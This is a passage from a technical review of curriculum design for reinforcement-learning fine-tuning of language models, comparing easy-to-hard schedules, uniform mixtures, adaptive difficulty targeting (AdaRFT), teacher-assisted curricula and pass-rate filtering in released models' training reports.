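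At least one other experiment supports easy-to-hard ordering. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-to-hard training beat random order, and hard-to-easy training did worst. Random order often learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy. A curriculum that adapted to the model did best, though this was the method the paper proposed.

### The last stage and what replay protects

The clearest evidence against staged training comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They pretrained a small, 107-million-parameter model entirely on synthetic stories, so they knew exactly what its pretraining data contained. In the stories, people give, lend, sell and break things, and some of the people are related to each other. The team varied both depth, which is the number of events that affect the object in the question, and complexity, which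 is the amount of distracting activity around it.

There were four kinds of question. Deductive questions asked what state an object ended up in, and abductive ones asked for a missing event or starting fact. Inductive questions asked for the rule behind several family relationships, and analogy questions applied a relationship between one pair of people to another person. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning steps matched too.

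The model was pretrained only on shallow, simple stories. GRPO training to extend its range used either a uniform mixture of all the chosen difficulties or three blocks ordered from easy to hard. Both schedules used 220,000 tasks. The table shows how many points higher pass@1 was with the uniform mixture than with the three blocks.

| Question type | Blocks sorted by complexity | Blocks sorted by depth |
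|---|---|---|
| Deductive | +4.9 | +7.5 |
| Abductive | +5.3 | +10.1 |
| Inductive | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Analogy | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| All | +3.7 | +6.1 |

Splitting the training into more blocks made the results even worse. Order had little effect on inductive and analogy questions, which made up less than a tenth of the training tasks and depend less on depth and complexity.

Runs that ended on hard problems did better on hard problems than runs that ended on easy ones, and the reverse held for easy problems, but neither order matched the uniform mixture overall. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to recency, since later updates overwrite some of what the model learned earlier. The model also spends part of each block adjusting to the new problems. They point out that several papers reporting gains from curricula did not hold the total training budget fixed.

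The team then tried replay, drawing 20% of the training tasks from blocks the model had already finished. This helped mainly on the easier half of the range, up to depth 5 or complexity 3, and made little consistent difference on harder stories. In an easy-to-hard schedule, replayed tasks are always easier than the current block, so replay can limit forgetting but does little to teach the hardest problems. A uniform mixture gives the same protection against forgetting without a separate review stage.

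The range of the training data mattered as well as its order. Extending the data in both depth and complexity generally worked better than extending it in only one. Training only on the deepest or most complex stories usually did worse than training on the middle of the range. On abductive questions outside the training range, pass@128 fell significantly below the pretrained model's for six of the ten training mixtures.

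The team ran each schedule only once. The leads on deductive and abductive questions are too large to come from the choice of test questions, but differences between training runs could account for some of them. The team didn't repeat the curriculum comparison on larger models. The order may have mattered much more in Zhu's experiment than in Mordig's because Mordig's models started with some ability on most of the training levels, while Zhu's had never seen most of the harder stories.

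### Letting the model's results set the difficulty

A fixed schedule can move on too early or too late. AdaRFT, a method from Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, instead adjusts the difficulty after every batch. Before training, a reference model attempts each problem 128 times, and the percentage of failures becomes the problem's difficulty score. Each training step then works as follows:

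1. The trainer picks the problems whose scores are closest to a target difficulty T.
2. The model attempts them, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates its weights.
3. The trainer raises the target if the average reward was above a chosen level β, and lowers it if the reward was below.

The rule for the new target is

new T = T + η × tanh(α × (average reward − β))

The trainer also keeps T within the range of scores in the dataset. The step size η limits how far the target can move, α sets how sharply it reacts, and tanh prevents sudden jumps. With T = 40, η = 10, α = 2 and β = 0.5, the target rises to 43.8 if the model solves 70% of the batch and falls to 36.2 if it solves 30%.

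Shi and colleagues tested AdaRFT with PPO on two Qwen models, using sets of 10,000 competition problems that were mostly easy, mostly hard or evenly spread. They report that it cut training time by up to half and raised final accuracy. The benefits were largest for the unbalanced sets, where most problems in a random batch are more likely to be too easy or too hard. Aiming for a 50% success rate worked best.

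The method needs no extra rollouts during training, but scoring the 10,000 problems beforehand takes 128 attempts at each, or 1.28 million in total. Shi and colleagues found that 64 attempts per problem would usually give nearly the same scores. They also suggest using human or GPT-4o difficulty ratings to save computation. Those ratings correlated only weakly with the reference model's success rate (−0.34 and −0.32), so each explains little more than a tenth of the variation in success rate between problems.

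AdaRFT also doesn't adjust its target difficulty when the model forgets easy problems it no longer practises, because it responds only to rewards on the current batch.

Aiming for a 50% success rate throughout training may not give the best final model either. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* re-measured difficulty during training and moved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through five overlapping bands of GSM8K problems. The model solved problems in the easiest band in 5 to 7 of eight attempts, those in the third band in 3 to 5, those in the fourth in 2 to 4, and those in the hardest in 1 to 3. Training moved to the next band when the model's accuracy on held-out problems from the current band stopped improving.

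| Training | Lowest of three runs | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.1 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Medium band throughout | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Sorted once, easy to hard | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| Staged, up to the fourth band | 65.4 | 65.9 | 66.8 |
| Staged, then 100 updates in the hardest band | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.6 |

Going one step beyond medium difficulty gained 1.4 points over staying at medium, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions, and it helped in all three runs. The comparison favored the first three methods, because they were scored at whichever checkpoint did best on the test, while the staged runs chose theirs without using test scores. However, the staged method beat sorting the problems once by only three questions in one run and five in another.

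Continuing to the hardest band lowered accuracy in every run, although the model could still solve those problems in one to three of eight attempts. The table has no result for models that spent the extra 100 updates in the fourth band, so some of the drop could come from longer training rather than harder problems.

Difficulty labels also went out of date quickly in the study. Of 270 problems in the medium band before training, only 56 were still there at the end. About three quarters of the way through, the sorted run reached problems that the starting model had solved 40% of the time, but the model in training now solved 56% of them. Problems scheduled as hard had become medium by the time the model reached them, which may explain why sorting the problems only once worked nearly as well.

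### Curricula that add worked solutions

No ordering helps with problems that the model never solves unless something else produces a first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with a small number of worked solutions from a teacher. They repeated three steps in each of three rounds:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each problem, with three random seeds. The average position of the first correct answer puts the problem in one of five groups. The two hardest are Frontier, where the first success comes after attempt 32, and Beyond, where none comes within 256.
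2. The team fine-tunes the model on solutions to 20 problems, taking the ten closest to the easier edge of each of these two groups.
3. The model trains with GRPO on the hardest groups, plus as many easier groups as it needs to earn regular rewards.

Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 on MATH500 and two years of AIME by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Pass@1, the accuracy of single attempts, also improved for every model.

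The team describes this as moving beyond the base model's reasoning limits, but the base model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 256 times. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. More varied wrong reasoning could therefore also raise pass@256 by luck.

The method also differs from ordinary RLVR in both the order of the problems and the presence of a teacher, so the comparison supports the combined method but doesn't isolate the curriculum's contribution. Testing the problems again in every round takes a lot of compute, with up to 768 attempts per problem each time.

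Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeReason*, used easier problems for supervised fine-tuning and harder ones for reinforcement learning. They reasoned that supervised fine-tuning teaches knowledge efficiently, while reinforcement learning is better suited to problems that require long reasoning. An instruction-tuned 4B model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked solutions to problems rated 1 to 3, then trained it with GRPO on those rated 4 or 5.

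The next table gives results for WebInstruct-Verified, a broad collection of questions that is one of their two datasets. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge across 285 fields, and BBEH is a harder successor to BBH.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | BBEH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.8 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 12.2 | 37.6 |
| Supervised only | 68.6 | 46.8 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
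| Supervised, then supervised on hard problems | 68.6 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 41.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning on random problems | 68.6 | 47.8 | 39.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Supervised on easy, then reinforcement learning on hard | 68.4 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 16.7 | 43.8 |

Most of the improvement over reinforcement learning alone came from adding a supervised stage. Dividing the problems by difficulty rather than at random added another 0.9 points. More than half of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond, where the difference is equivalent to about four of 198 questions.

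The hard problems also covered a much narrower range of subjects. Mathematics made up about 78% of the problems rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5, while the easier ones included history, biology, business and psychology. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject. After a final stage of mostly hard mathematics, the model scored within 0.2 points of the supervised-only model on MMLU-Pro and higher on the other three tests. The result was similar with the second dataset, where the average rose from 37.7% to 39.6% and the MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.4 points. Broad supervised training beforehand may make a narrow hard stage much less likely to harm performance in other subjects.

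### Difficulty mixes in released models

Developers of large models also favour hard problems, but they usually exclude those the model can't yet learn from. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with an open-weight model of 501 billion parameters. The company collected several million tasks with checkable answers and kept nearly one million of the most difficult and reliable. It dropped tasks on which all or most attempts failed, and those on which all or most succeeded. Training then produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 100 per task on average.

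The team also looked for tasks that were hard only because they were flawed, such as those with missing information, an inaccessible website or an overly strict time limit. It discarded any command-line task that a strong model failed on all of a set number of attempts. This probably removed some valid tasks, but it kept many broken ones out of training.

Beam's training mixture changed five times. The model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of the run, then only on software engineering until 65%. Software scores held steady during the first of these phases, and science and programming scores did not fall during the second. The score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the run, before any search tasks were added.

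Encouragingly, narrow training on hard tasks did not cause the losses in other subjects sometimes seen in smaller models. The results don't show what prevented these losses. It may have helped that Beam was far larger than those models, had already been through a short supervised stage, and was trained on other subjects before and after the narrow phases. Reflection AI also added harder software tasks 83% of the way through the run. Accuracy on the software test DeepSWE rose from 35% shortly before the change to 41% at the end, but continued training could have produced some of this gain without the harder tasks.

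Reports on more specialized models describe a wide range of mixtures. *S1-VL* (2026) and *P1-VL* (2026) cover models that solve science problems with images, *LiteResearcher* (2026) covers a model that researches questions online, and *AgentOmnia* (2026) covers a model for general agent tasks.

| Model | Problems used for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| *S1-VL* | Pass rates below 40% |
| *P1-VL* | Pass rates up to 70% at first, with a lower limit later |
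| *LiteResearcher* | One to seven correct attempts out of eight, measured again before each stage |
| *AgentOmnia* | An even spread of pass rates from 0% to 80% |

All four remove the easiest problems, but they differ on how many medium-difficulty problems to keep. They also differ in how much their supervised data overlaps with their reinforcement-learning data. The S1-VL team fine-tuned its model on 60,000 correct solutions to the same hard problems it used for reinforcement learning, whereas Hu and colleagues kept the two sets separate. The AgentOmnia team let 10% to 20% of the data overlap to limit how far the model drifted. Like LiteResearcher, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) addresses outdated difficulty measurements by using intermediate versions of the model to filter the remaining problems during training.

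Developers' published recipes don't necessarily show what works best. *QUBRIC* (2026) directly compares pass-rate ranges for a 32B model, using written grading criteria instead of a simple answer check. The ArenaHard benchmark tests responses to demanding and creative requests, and PLawBench is a separate benchmark.

| Pass rates in training | Examples | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | PLawBench |
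|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The hardest range gave the smallest gains on both parts of ArenaHard, but it also had fewer than half as many examples as the others, so we can't tell from this comparison whether those problems were too hard or too few.
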